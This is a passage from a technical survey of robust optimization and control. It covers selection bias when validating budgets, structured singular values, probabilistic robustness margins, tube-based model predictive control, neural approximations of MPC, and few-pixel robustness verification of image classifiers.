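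Even the correct formula gives the wrong probability if the planner picks a budget because it did well on test data. Suppose a planner has 20 plans with different budgets, each of which actually fails in 5% of cases. One such plan has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 tests in a row, so if the planner tested only one plan and it passed every test, that would justify 95% confidence in a failure rate below 5%. If the planner instead gives each plan its own 59 tests and reports any plan that passes them all, the chance that at least one passes, and so leads to a false claim, is 63%, even though each individual test was sound.

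The planner can solve this problem by choosing a plan using one part of the data and then testing it once on 59 held-out cases. A plan that fails in 5% of cases has only a 4.8% chance of passing this test, however many plans the planner tried before. If the plan does not pass, the planner needs new cases for the next attempt, because adjusting the plan and testing it on the same cases brings the problem back.

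Another solution is to correct for the number of plans. If the planner allows each of the 20 plans a 0.25% risk of a false claim, the union bound keeps the total risk to at most 5%. Each plan must then pass 117 tests instead of 59. The planner can use the same 117 cases for every plan, because the union bound does not require the plans' results to be independent. For a failure rate of one in a million, the requirement rises from three million to six million tests. The correction is modest, but it must count every plan the planner was prepared to report, including those that failed.

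If a larger budget never turns a safe case into a failure, the planner can choose the smallest budget that passes all 59 tests and keep the 95% confidence without correcting for the number of budgets available. This is the same as setting a margin at the largest recorded value. The planner needs to check that the condition holds, because a larger budget can change the whole decision, as it did in the portfolio of 150 stocks.

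Planners who discard extreme samples face a similar restriction. O'Sullivan and colleagues require them to fix the number of discarded samples before anyone looks at the data. They point out that an earlier method for verifying neural networks set this number only after all the samples were known, which undermines its use of the bound.

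## How does robust control decide how much model error to allow?

The uncertain quantities so far have been numbers, such as weights, prices and travel times. An engineer who controls a machine must also allow for behaviour that the model leaves out, such as a delay or a part that bends. In robust control, the engineer represents this behaviour as an unknown system inside the feedback loop, then works out how large that system can be before the loop becomes unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow instead of dying out.

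### An unknown block and its weight

Suppose a cart runs along a track toward a target, and its controller sets the speed to k times the remaining distance. In the model, the motor reaches the commanded speed at once, so the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of 2.7 every 1/k seconds. The real motor responds up to 0.1 seconds late. If k is too large, this delay makes the cart swing back and forth past the target, farther each time.

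The engineer writes

real motor = model × (1 + WΔ).

Here Δ is the unknown block, which can be any stable linear system that does not amplify a signal at any frequency. The *uncertainty weight* W sets how large the relative error may be at each frequency. A short delay causes more error for fast commands than for slow ones. If the command oscillates at ω radians per second, the delayed response differs from the model's by at most 0.1ω times its amplitude. A weight of 0.1ω therefore covers the delay, allowing an error of 10% at 1 radian per second and 100% at 10.

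Engineers can also fit the weight to data. In *dkpy*, Adams, Dahdah and Forbes (2025) present software that calculates each variant's relative error against a nominal model at every tested frequency, then fits a weight that lies above all the errors. Their example uses 40 simulated variants of an aircraft's rudder and aileron actuators. The weight covers those variants, but engineers need separate evidence that it also covers the actuators on a real aircraft.

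### The small-gain condition

M is everything in the loop except Δ, including the weight. A signal passes through both M and Δ each time it goes around the loop. Under the *small-gain condition*, their combined amplification is below 1 at every frequency, so the signal shrinks on each pass and a loop that is stable without the error stays stable with it. Since Δ amplifies by at most 1, the condition is met if M amplifies by less than 1. Packard and Doyle (1993) note in *The Complex Structured Singular Value* that for linear systems this limit on M is also necessary if Δ can be any block of the allowed size.

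For the cart, M amplifies by

0.1ω × k/√(ω² + k²),

which is always less than 0.1k. The condition therefore holds for any k below 10. To allow for a delay of 0.2 seconds, the engineer doubles the weight, which halves the limit on k to 5. The cart then takes twice as long to close the same distance. It also follows a moving target less closely: if the target oscillates at 1 radian per second, the tracking error rises from 10% to 20% of the target's movement.

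The effect of a larger weight depends on the frequency. With k just under 10, the weight at 1 radian per second could be ten times larger without breaking the condition. At very high frequencies the weight is already almost at its limit, so any increase there forces the engineer to lower k.

The limit of 10 is conservative, because a pure delay of 0.1 seconds makes this loop unstable only when k reaches 15.7. Most of the gap comes from the weight, 0.1ω, which keeps growing with frequency even though the relative error from a delay never exceeds 200%. A weight that follows the delay's actual error up to that peak and then stays there raises the limit on k to about 14.8. The rest of the gap remains because Δ also includes errors of the same size that are not delays.

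### When several errors share one block

Most machines have several sources of error. In an example from Packard and Doyle, a weight hangs on a spring with a damper, and the mass, the stiffness and the damping each have their own error. If an engineer merges such errors into a single block, the uncertainty set also includes errors that carry a signal from one component into another, which may be physically impossible.

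Suppose that at some frequency the known part of a loop is the matrix with zeros on its diagonal and 10 and 0.01 off it:

u_1 = 10v_2 and u_2 = 0.01v_1.

The error block turns the signals u_1 and u_2 back into v_1 and v_2. If it can mix them, it can set v_2 = 0.1u_1. Then u_1 = 10 × 0.1u_1 = u_1, so the signal sustains itself and the loop is unstable. The matrix amplifies signals by at most 10, so the small-gain condition also limits an unstructured block to a size of 0.1.

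Now suppose the errors are two separate numbers, with v_1 = δ_1u_1 and v_2 = δ_2u_2. A signal has to pass through both errors before it returns to its starting point, which gives

u_1 = 10 × δ_2 × 0.01 × δ_1 × u_1 = 0.1δ_1δ_2u_1.

The signal sustains itself only if δ_1δ_2 = 10. If both errors have the same limit, this cannot happen until the limit reaches √10, or about 3.16. Ignoring the structure gives a limit about 32 times too small.

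The *structured singular value*, μ, expresses this limit as a single number. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the permitted structure and lets a signal sustain itself. If no such error exists, μ is 0. Its value is 1/√10, or about 0.316, for the two separate errors and 10 for the unstructured block. A loop that is stable without errors remains stable for all permitted errors of size up to 1 exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

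Stability here depends on a product of errors, so checking only the corners of the budgeted set is not enough. Suppose each error can be as large as r and the budget Γ is 1. If only one error differs from zero, as at the corners, the product δ_1δ_2 is zero and the loop is safe for any r. But the set also includes the case where both errors equal r/2, and their product reaches 10 when r is about 6.3. In Bertsimas and Sim's linear constraints, by contrast, the worst case was always at a corner.

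### Why engineers calculate bounds

If the engineer in the two-error example measures u_2 and v_2 in a unit 31.6 times smaller, both entries of the matrix become 0.316. The errors δ_1 and δ_2 stay the same because each relates two signals measured in the same unit. The rescaled matrix amplifies by at most 0.316, which equals μ.

Every such rescaling gives an upper bound on μ, and finding the lowest bound is a convex problem that computers solve efficiently. According to *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020), the lowest bound equals μ if there are at most three separate blocks of complex-valued errors, or at most five if the matrix M is real. With more blocks, it may exceed μ.

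Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general, so research has concentrated on bounds, as *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) notes. The problem is harder when the errors must be real numbers, such as an error in a mass. Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within any fixed factor of μ for such errors.

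An upper bound guarantees that the loop is stable for all errors below some size, while a lower bound comes with a specific error that destabilizes it. If the upper bound is 1.25 and the lower bound is 1, the loop is stable for all errors smaller than 1/1.25 = 0.8, and some error of size 1 makes it unstable. The bounds don't settle whether errors between those sizes can destabilize the loop, so an engineer who needs a proof can allow only errors smaller than 0.8.

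Adams and colleagues explain that, in practice, engineers check the upper bound only at a finite list of frequencies. The check can miss a narrow peak between two of these frequencies, so passing it does not prove stability unless the engineer also rules out such peaks.

Engineers can use μ to guarantee performance as well as stability. They express the performance requirement as a limit on how much the loop may amplify disturbances, then add a fictitious error block that would destabilize the loop if amplification exceeded this limit. Packard and Doyle show that one value of μ then bounds both the amplification and the size of the errors for which the guarantee holds. If μ is below 0.8, amplification stays below 0.8 times its limit for all errors up to 1.25 times the specified size. If the engineer can only bring μ below 2, the guarantee covers errors up to half the specified size and allows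 amplification up to twice the limit.

### Accepting a few unstable cases

Another way to allow larger errors is to accept that a small share of them will cause instability. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2008), in *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, define the *probabilistic robustness margin* as the largest radius at which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the uncertainty set's volume meets the requirement. Random sampling can estimate this margin even for requirements where nobody knows how to calculate the worst-case limit.

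In one example, a control system has three uncertain parameters and ε is 0.1%. At radius 1, all 7,060 samples met the requirement, while at radius 2 only 61 of 65 did. Further tests placed the margin between 1.25 and 1.375. Rules like those for testing a failure rate determine how many samples are needed.

Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, give an example where the worst-case limit is also known. The stability of their system depends on a polynomial with 12 uncertain coefficients, each of which can deviate by up to r. An exact test shows that every case is stable if r is below 0.021. At r = 0.03, they took 100,000 samples, with each coefficient drawn independently and uniformly from its interval, and 99.951% were stable.

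Raising r from 0.021 to 0.03 makes the 12-dimensional box about 72 times larger by volume, yet only about one case in 2,000 is unstable. Lagoa and Barmish compare the unstable regions to icicles because they reach far toward the nominal values but are thin and contain little volume. The worst-case limit depends only on how close the nearest unstable region comes to the nominal values.

The 99.951% figure applies to a uniform distribution, which the real coefficients may not follow. Lagoa and Barmish therefore also consider every distribution in which the coefficients are independent and symmetric, and large deviations are no more likely than small ones. To get a lower bound for all these distributions, they count a sample as stable only if every case in the box between it and the nominal values is stable. This gives an estimated probability of stability of at least 99.936%.

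Sampling uniformly is not always cautious enough. Lagoa and Barmish estimate that the output voltage of a circuit with two uncertain capacitors has a 69% probability of staying within its limit under the uniform distribution. Under another distribution in the same class, the probability is only 49%. This second distribution concentrates the capacitances in a smaller range around their nominal values, so more precise manufacturing would make this circuit fail more often.

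*Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) argues that worst-case limits can mislead, since a worst-case design still carries risk and can even be riskier than a probabilistic one. Chen, Zhou and Aravena illustrate this in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) with two controllers for a system with two uncertain parameters. Controller A is stable for all deviations up to 49.6 and controller B only up to 46.4, so A looks more robust. But if deviations can reach 60, their formulas show that A is stable for 84% of the possible deviations and B for 92.5%. B is the better choice only if deviations above 50 are likely enough, and the researchers acknowledge that designers usually do not know how likely they are.

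### Structure and probability compared

In the loop with two separate errors, accounting for structure raises the limit from 0.1 to 3.16. The guarantee still covers every possible case, because accounting for structure excludes only cases that cannot occur. A probabilistic margin can raise the limit further by leaving out some cases that can occur. Suppose the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −r and r, and the loop is unstable whenever δ_1δ_2 is 10 or more. An engineer who accepts a 1% risk of instability can then raise r to about 3.5, although the loop would be unstable if both errors equaled 3.4.

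As with a budget, the 1% figure is unreliable if the errors share a common cause. If that cause makes the two errors equal, the probability of instability at r = 3.5 rises from 0.9% to almost 10%. The worst-case limit of 3.16 stays the same because it already allows for both errors reaching their extremes together. That limit would also hold if an adversary chose the errors, but the 1% figure would no longer apply.

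The worst-case guarantee fails if the assumed structure is wrong. Suppose both errors equal 3, which is within the limit, but the wiring also lets 1% of u_1 leak into v_2. The two errors return 90% of the signal to its starting point and the leak returns the other 10%, so the signal sustains itself. Before relying on the larger limit, the engineer must either have evidence that the two components are separate or include the leak as a third error.

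## Why is robust model predictive control over-conservative, and what does feedback recover?

In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller makes a new plan after every time step. Each plan is the sequence of inputs that minimizes an objective function while keeping the predicted *states* within their limits over the next N time steps, the *horizon*. A state is the list of numbers that describes the process at one moment, such as its temperatures and pressures.

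In robust MPC, the constraints must hold for every sequence of disturbances in the uncertainty set. *Min-max* MPC also compares plans by their worst-case cost, while other versions use the cost without disturbances. Many versions choose a single sequence of inputs, fixed in advance for the whole horizon. The controller will measure the state and revise the plan after one step, but the optimization does not account for this, which causes much of the excess caution in robust MPC.

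### A fixed plan and a plan with feedback

Let x be the water level in a tank, in centimetres above or below the halfway mark. At each step it changes to

x⁺ = x + u + w,

where u is what a pump adds or removes and w is an unpredictable inflow or outflow between −1 and 1. The level must stay between −10 and 10.

Under a fixed plan, the disturbances add up, so after k steps the level can be k centimetres from where the plan put it. The planned level must therefore be within 9 centimetres of the halfway mark after one step, within 5 after five steps, and exactly at the mark after ten. No planned level is safe after eleven steps, so a horizon of more than ten steps has no solution, however powerful the pump, even though a real controller could cancel each disturbance one step after it arrives.

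Now let the plan consist of a level z and an input v for each step, and let the pump also correct half of any error:

u = v − 0.5(x − z).

The error e = x − z then follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Its magnitude is at most 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and it never exceeds 2. The planned level can therefore range from −8 to 8, whatever the horizon. The correction is at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the plan must leave one unit of pump capacity free.

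Feedback reduces the margin at step ten from 10 to 2 without any new assumption about w, because the calculations with and without feedback allow the same disturbances. Learning a smaller set of models or ruling out physically impossible errors, by contrast, would change the uncertainty set.

A gain of 1 instead of 0.5 would limit the error to 1. No controller can guarantee a smaller error, because none can react to a disturbance before it arrives. Both gains require one unit of pump capacity, but a gain of 1 typically makes larger corrections. If the disturbances are independent, a gain of 1 gives corrections with the same standard deviation as the disturbances, while a gain of 0.5 gives corrections with 0.58 times that standard deviation. If the pump can't move a full unit per step, no controller can hold the level against a disturbance of 1 at every step.

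### Tubes and tightened constraints

A *tube* is a planned path with a set around it at each step, large enough to contain the real state for every allowed disturbance. *Constraint tightening* reduces the limits by the size of these sets, and the controller then solves a nominal problem with the reduced limits. In the tank, the limit on the planned level falls from 10 to 9, then 8.5, then 8.25 over the first three steps and approaches 8, while the reserved pump capacity rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1.

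In *Robust and Stochastic MPC; what is the correct formulation?*, Mayne (2019) explains that for linear systems the sets around the path grow at every step but converge to a finite limit if the feedback makes errors die out. The designer can calculate these sets in advance and use the final one for all later steps. If a small violation probability ε is acceptable, the designer can replace the largest possible error with a bound that the real error exceeds with probability at most ε.

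Tubes avoid the much larger calculation required by the most general min-max problem, in which each input may depend on all the disturbances so far. If every disturbance is either +1 or −1, a 10-step plan contains 1,023 separate inputs and a 30-step plan contains more than a billion.

A controller that re-plans also needs *recursive feasibility*, which means that if its problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step under any allowed disturbance. The usual proof drops the first step of the old plan and adds one step at the end. For the added step to be safe, the old plan must end in a *terminal set*, where a known simple controller can keep the state indefinitely.

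### Recourse in optimization

Feedback is a form of recourse in control. In optimization, decisions that can wait for some of the data are called *adjustable*. Suppose ten shops each need 10 crates, and any of them may need 5 more. The table shows how many crates a depot must stock.

| | All ten shops may need more | At most two shops may need more |
|---|---|---|
| Depot ships before it knows the needs | 150 | 150 |
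| Depot ships after it knows them | 150 | 110 |

Without recourse, a budget of two saves nothing, because each shop has its own constraint with a single uncertain number and so must get 15 crates. Recourse also saves nothing if all ten shops can need more at once. Together, the budget and recourse save 40 crates. Moving from the left column to the right requires new evidence about demand, but going from 150 to 110 crates within the right column requires only the ability to ship later.

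Finding the best response to every possible outcome is intractable in general. Planners therefore often use *affine policies*, in which each adjustable decision is a constant plus multiples of the observed deviations. The optimizer chooses the constants and multiples in advance. If the coefficients of the adjustable decisions are certain, the robust counterpart of a linear program over a budgeted set is still a linear program. For the depot, the best policy is to send 10 + 5ζ_j crates to shop j, where ζ_j is 1 if the shop needs five more. The tank's feedback is also an affine policy, because it subtracts half of the latest disturbance, a quarter of the one before, and so on.

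When the budget is one and quantities can deviate only in the harmful direction, the best affine policy is as good in the worst case as any other policy. The uncertainty set then has n + 1 corners, one with no deviation and one for each of the n quantities at its extreme. A planner can choose the best response at each corner, and a single affine rule always fits all n + 1 responses. Linear constraints that hold at the corners also hold everywhere between them.

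For larger budgets, affine policies can be worse than the best policy. El Housni and Goyal (2021), in *On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets*, bound the loss for two-stage problems with uncertain demands and non-negative recourse coefficients. The worst-case cost is at most the optimum times a factor that grows very slowly, like log n / log log n. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that is better by more than a constant multiple. Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2010) proved in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multistage Robust Optimization* that affine policies are optimal for one-dimensional systems like the tank when each disturbance has its own interval and costs are convex in the state and linear in the inputs.

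These results depend on how the policy measures deviations. Suppose at most one of ten shops will report a shortage or a surplus, and correcting either takes a full van, so one van is enough. If the policy is affine in the signed deviation, each shop's allocation must be at least 1 at both +1 and −1, and therefore also at zero. The policy then needs ten vans even when no shop reports a shortage or surplus. A policy that responds separately to shortages and surpluses again needs only one.

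### Mayne's critique

Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, argued that much research on the subject did not meet the needs of the process industries, the largest users of MPC. His first objection was complexity. A modest industrial problem has 150 states, 50 inputs and about 50 limits on its outputs, and even without uncertainty its horizon is limited to about ten steps. If the controller must also satisfy the limits for a few thousand sampled disturbance sequences, the problem has roughly 100,000 constraints. Plant staff who are not specialists also have to maintain the controller and understand what it does.

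Mayne also objected to how researchers formulate the problem. Most papers optimize over fixed input sequences because good families of feedback rules are hard to find for nonlinear systems. With fixed inputs, the predicted paths can spread so far that the problem becomes infeasible, especially if the system is unstable without control. The paths can also differ greatly from what the plant will do, so operators can't rely on them. But choosing a new feedback rule for every step of the horizon seems harder than designing one rule in advance, which MPC was meant to avoid.

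He suggested solving nominal problems online with limits tightened to, for example, half the original range, and using extensive offline computation to find out how much tightening the plant needs. He presented this only as proof that simpler strategies exist. For nonlinear systems the offline problem is complex, and solving it with sampled disturbances gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Evidence from energy systems supports using tightened nominal problems. In *Efficient Robust Dispatch of Combined Heat and Power Systems*, Jiang, Wan and colleagues (2020) planned a day's operation of a local electricity and heating network. With hourly decisions, their tightened problem had 869 variables, the same number as the nominal problem, while a min-max version with affine policies had about 7,400. With decisions every five minutes, the tightened problem took 8.3 seconds to solve on average, and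 the min-max version took 779 seconds. However, the network model was linear, and Mayne's doubts about robust MPC were strongest for nonlinear systems.

### The robustness that nominal control already has

Mayne also recommended comparing stochastic MPC, which uses the probabilities of the disturbances, with ordinary MPC. He cited Wonham's 1969 warning that modelling random disturbances improves feedback control only marginally unless the disturbances are very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway".

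McAllister and Rawlings (2023) compare nominal and stochastic MPC theoretically in *The Stochastic Robustness of Nominal and Stochastic Model Predictive Control*. Under their strictest definition, a controller is robust if, for every disturbance sequence, the effect of the starting state fades and the remaining distance from the target depends only on the size of the disturbances. A weaker definition requires this only on average. They prove that nominal MPC, which does not model disturbances, meets both definitions if the disturbances are small enough. Stochastic MPC meets the weaker definition but does not necessarily meet the stricter one for nonlinear systems. MPC with tightened constraints meets both for the same disturbances that stochastic MPC allows.

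McAllister and Rawlings illustrate the difference between the definitions with the system x⁺ = (0.9 + w)x, where w is −0.2, 0 or 0.2 and averages zero. If w is always 0.2, x grows by 10% per step without limit. But on average, x² shrinks by at least 15% per step.

Nominal control of the tank is robust in the strict sense if the target is the halfway mark and the pump is strong enough. The controller sets u = −x at each step, so the level then stays within 1 of the target. But if the optimal plan holds the level at the hard limit of 10, the next harmful disturbance takes it to 11. Nominal feedback returns the level to its target, but constraint tightening is still needed to keep it within the limit. The theorem for nominal MPC also doesn't specify how small the disturbances must be in a particular plant.

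### Tubes that change shape

A tube of constant width is easy to calculate but wider than necessary at the start. In the tank example, a constant margin of 2 limits the planned level to 8 from the first step, although 9 would be safe then. The constant margin makes no difference later in the plan, but it can rule out starting states that the pump could handle.

*Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (Diaconescu, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of tube. *Rigid* tubes move a set of fixed size and shape along the path, *homothetic* tubes can also scale the set, and *elastic* tubes can adjust its sides separately. The main benefits of the two flexible kinds are better performance and a larger set of starting states from which the controller can operate, but they require solving a larger optimization problem at every step.

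To limit that drawback, Diaconescu and colleagues build their tubes from *zonotopes*, shapes formed by adding line segments. They have to check that each set, after one step of motion and disturbance, fits inside the next. The check involves lists of D numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 1. These lists form the same shape as a budget of one. Describing this shape by its flat sides takes 2ᴰ inequalities, but it has only 2D corners. For 20 numbers, that is about a million sides and 40 corners. Using the corners keeps the problem linear. Part of the calculation can also be done in advance, which makes the online problem smaller but can rule out some safe tubes.

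In *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems*, Badalamenti, Borja-Conde and colleagues (2026) extend flexible tubes to nonlinear systems. Their controller chooses the position of every side of the tube together with an input for each corner, and blends the corner inputs for states in between. To make the problem convex, they write the system's equations as differences of convex functions and replace part of each with a straight-line bound.

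They identify two remaining sources of conservatism. The straight-line bounds allow motions the real system cannot make, and blending corner inputs excludes some feedback rules that would work. A more detailed tube shape can enlarge the set of starting states but takes longer to compute. Better feedback therefore removes only part of the conservatism in nonlinear MPC.

### A neural network in place of the optimizer

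Another way to reduce the online computation is to solve the optimization problem for many states in advance and train a neural network to reproduce the solutions. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the network's error as a disturbance to the input. They choose a limit ε on this error, tighten the MPC constraints to allow for it, and train a network that stays within the limit.

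Their proof bounds the error between training points. Suppose the network is within ε₀ of the correct input at every training point, and that the outputs of the MPC and the network change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance between states. At a distance r from the nearest training point, the error is at most

ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)r.

To keep this below ε, every state must have a training point within (ε − ε₀)/(L₁ + L₂). In a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations, this distance was 0.006 and the training set contained 6.4 million points. Halving the distance would take about 16 times as many points, because the state has four dimensions.

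The network computed an input in 0.59 milliseconds on average, about 35 times faster than the optimizer. It violated no limits in 100 simulated runs with 16,000 inputs in total. The design allowed errors of up to 0.05, but the largest was 0.00086, so the constraints left room for an error 58 times as large as any in the test.

Alsmeier and colleagues use a fixed plan to predict how errors spread, so the required margin can grow with the horizon. In their example of a drone that moves vertically, the bound lets any error grow by 5% per step, on top of new errors. With a 30-step (1.5-second) horizon, the tightening removes about 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range by the last step before the end. The same formula would rule out every velocity 46 steps ahead.

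Much of this loss comes from the bound, not from the missing feedback. An input error of up to 3 newtons changes the drone's velocity by at most 0.15 metres per second in one step. These changes add up, but none of them grows, since drag only reduces them. After 29 steps, the errors are at most about 4.4 metres per second in velocity and 3.1 metres in altitude, while the bound allows 9.4 for each. Using these smaller limits would cut the losses to about 18% of the velocity range and 10% of the altitude range, even without feedback. Alsmeier and colleagues note that a tube with feedback could limit the growth in error, but only under conditions they do not establish.

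The certificate also depends on estimates. For the reactor, the researchers based L₁ on the steepest slope they found at 10,000 sampled states, but a steeper one may exist elsewhere. They used a grid to estimate the set of states where the MPC can operate. The proof also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth region of the MPC's control law, and the researchers acknowledge that dense sampling alone does not ensure this. The simulations are consistent with the guarantee but do not prove that these conditions hold.

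### A budget over the horizon

A budget can also limit the number of disturbances over time. Jiang and colleagues applied one to each source of uncertainty in their energy network, such as solar output or heat demand, and combined it with a feedback rule. The day has 288 five-minute intervals, so a budget of ten allows a source to be at its extreme for at most 50 minutes in total.

With the full box, the expected operating cost was $65,265. A budget of ten lowered it by $903, or 1.4%, and the plan violated a constraint in 3.5% of one million random samples. A budget of two saved $1,943, or 3%, with violations in 16.5% of samples. The samples came from the forecast intervals, so these violation rates may not hold when forecast errors persist. For example, afternoon cloud can keep solar output low for hours, longer than a 50-minute budget covers.

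In the tank example, a budget reduces the largest possible error much less when the controller already has strong feedback. The table shows this error many steps ahead, with disturbances over the whole horizon limited to a total of three full-sized ones.

| Controller | Disturbance possible at every step | Budget of three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | grows by 1 per step | 3 |
| Gain 0.1 | 10 | 2.71 |
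| Gain 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Gain 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a gain of 0.5, the effect of a disturbance halves at every step, so the last three disturbances account for most of the error. The budget has to cover those three anyway. A budget is most valuable when the controller corrects errors slowly or cannot correct them at all.

### When every new plan gets a fresh budget

Jiang and colleagues calculate one plan for the whole day, which needs only one budget per source. An MPC controller re-plans at every step, so it has to set the remaining budget each time.

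Suppose the tank's pump can move only 0.5 units per step. It cannot hold the level against a disturbance of 1 unit at every step. But the operator has evidence that disturbances add up to at most 2 units in any five consecutive steps, and the pump can offset that average of 0.4 units per step.

The level is 9, no disturbance has occurred recently, and the controller plans five steps ahead with the pump removing water at full capacity. In the worst case, the level rises to 9.5 and then 10, but the budget is then used up and the level falls, so the plan is safe. A disturbance of 1 then raises the level to 9.5. If the controller plans again with a fresh budget of two, the worst case is 10 after one step and 10.5 after two. No plan is safe, so the problem has no solution, even though the disturbance was within the uncertainty set. If the controller instead deducts the unit already used, the worst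 case is 10 and then 9.5, and the old plan still works.

The same difficulty can arise with any budget over time. The old plan protects against disturbance sequences whose sizes add up to at most Γ. After a disturbance of size s, it protects only against continuations that add up to at most Γ − s. A fresh budget also allows continuations that add up to between Γ − s and Γ. The old plan may fail for those, so the usual proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies. A box avoids this problem because a disturbance at one step does not change what the set allows at the next.

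Each new plan gets a fresh budget, and a budget of at least one allows a full disturbance in the plan's first step. If every plan must have a solution, the controller has to withstand a full disturbance at every step, just as it would under the box uncertainty set. With the weak pump it cannot do this, however safe the starting level. With a stronger pump it can, but only by giving up much of what the budget saved.

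In his 2019 comparison, Mayne describes a related difficulty for tubes. At each step, a controller can either continue the old planned path or restart from the measured state. Restarting is the usual practice and may give a lower objective value for the disturbances that actually occur, but it makes recursive feasibility harder to prove. One published method ensures recursive feasibility by adding a constraint on the first step that takes a lot of computation. Continuing the old path avoids this difficulty, much as deducting past deviations from a budget does.

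To track the budget in the tank, the controller must measure the disturbances accurately and store the last four, because each used unit becomes available again once it is more than four steps old. If the measurements are noisy, the controller can safely deduct only the smallest deviation consistent with them, and the remaining budget may again be larger than the old plan can handle.

Tracking can also give a false impression of safety if the budget comes from a probability. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of a full disturbance, independently of the others. The chance of more than two in five steps is about 0.12%, so a budget of two seems ample. If the first two steps both bring a disturbance, the tracked budget is zero for the rest, but the chance of at least one more disturbance in those three steps is 14%. The 0.12% applied only before the first two outcomes were known. If the budget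 is instead a physical limit, such as a fixed volume of water upstream, it shrinks as the water arrives, and the controller should deduct what has arrived.

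## What can a budget count when a neural network or a learned policy is verified?

For a neural network that classifies images, a budget can limit the number of changed pixels. For a policy that makes a series of decisions, a budget can limit how often the world departs from the model, or how much time those departures add.

### What a network verifier proves

An image classifier scores every label and picks the one with the highest score. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove something about a network's output for every input in a set. For a classifier, the set usually contains altered versions of one image, and the goal is to prove that they all get the same label as the original.

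Many verifiers use a box, in which every pixel may change by a small amount, such as 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Under a pixel budget, at most t pixels may change, but each can take any value. Neither set contains the other, so a proof for one does not cover the other. For example, making an image slightly brighter everywhere keeps it in the box but exceeds the pixel budget. Turning a single black pixel white stays within the budget but takes the image outside the box.

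For each rival label, fast verifiers compute a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the current label's lead over that rival. If each function's minimum over the set is above zero, no image in the set changes the label. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because a linear function may lie far below the true lead.

With a pixel budget, this smallest value is easy to find. The verifier calculates how far each pixel could lower the function and adds up the t largest amounts, just as Bertsimas and Sim's protection function adds up the Γ largest deviations. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example of a network with three inputs and a budget of two. One of its neurons has a value of 3.95 at the original input, and the three inputs can lower this by 11.55, 3 and 1.4. The neuron can fall to −12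 if all three inputs may change, but no lower than −10.6 if only two may. This tighter bound and similar gains in the other neurons raise the lower bound on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive.

They also prove that the smallest convex set containing all the few-pixel images is a budgeted set. Each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of its largest possible change in that direction. No fraction can exceed 1, and the fractions can add up to at most t. For images with hundreds of pixels, dropping the limit of 1 per pixel would hardly change the set's volume, but it would let the whole budget go to a single pixel. The bound for the neuron in the example would then fall to −19.15, which is worse than with no budget at all.

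### Avoiding 80 million proofs

Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so there are about 80 million ways to choose three of them and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. Each choice would need its own proof, because the chosen pixels can take any values.

One bound for all the choices at once is usually too loose. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried this with a budget of one pixel. For one digit network, the bound proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that an exact method had found robust. It did so for none of 94 such images on their largest digit network, and for none on networks trained on pictures of clothing or on colour photographs.

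Verifiers can instead group the choices. If the label cannot change when all the pixels in a group change together, it cannot change when any t of them do. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, illustrate such a grouping with seven points. With the letters A to G for the points, these seven groups of three contain all 21 pairs:

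ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG.

With a budget of two, seven proofs therefore replace 21. In a real image, a group of 50 pixels contains 19,600 sets of three, so a perfect grouping would need about 4,100 proofs instead of 80 million. Larger groups need fewer proofs, but more of them fail because more pixels may change at once.

When a proof fails for a group of pixels, CoVerD, the verifier built by Shapira and colleagues, splits the group into smaller ones. If a group of only t pixels still fails, CoVerD passes it to a slower exact solver, which either completes the proof or finds an altered image that the network labels differently. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later applied the budget within each group, so the proof for a group of 50 pixels no longer has to cover changes to all 50. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest problems, depending on the network.

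*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds another way to divide the problem, by naming pixels that have changed. With a budget of three, the verifier can start with one bound for all the choices. If that is inconclusive, it splits the problem into 784 cases, each assuming that a particular pixel is among the three. The bound for each case adds that pixel's largest effect to the two largest effects among the other pixels. Proving a case covers all 306,153 sets of three that include the named pixel. If the proof fails, the verifier names a second pixel, then a third, and finally calls the exact solver. Before it starts, it tests a sample of cases to estimate whether groups or named pixels will be faster, and it can also combine them.

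With a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases at a budget of five pixels, compared with 375 for the improved version of CoVerD and 100 for the original. Part of the gain, especially for convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition), came from processing many cases in parallel. FocusBranch proved 99.8% of the cases at a budget of three pixels and about 57% at six.

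The 740 cases exclude images for which an attack had already found five or fewer pixels that change the label. This removed about 30% of the correctly classified images, so FocusBranch proved robustness for about 61% of all correctly classified images. The networks were also small, with at most about 35,000 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested the largest on only ten images with a budget of three. They also used only ten colour photographs, of which five remained as candidates, and FocusBranch proved robustness for four.

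### What a pixel budget leaves out

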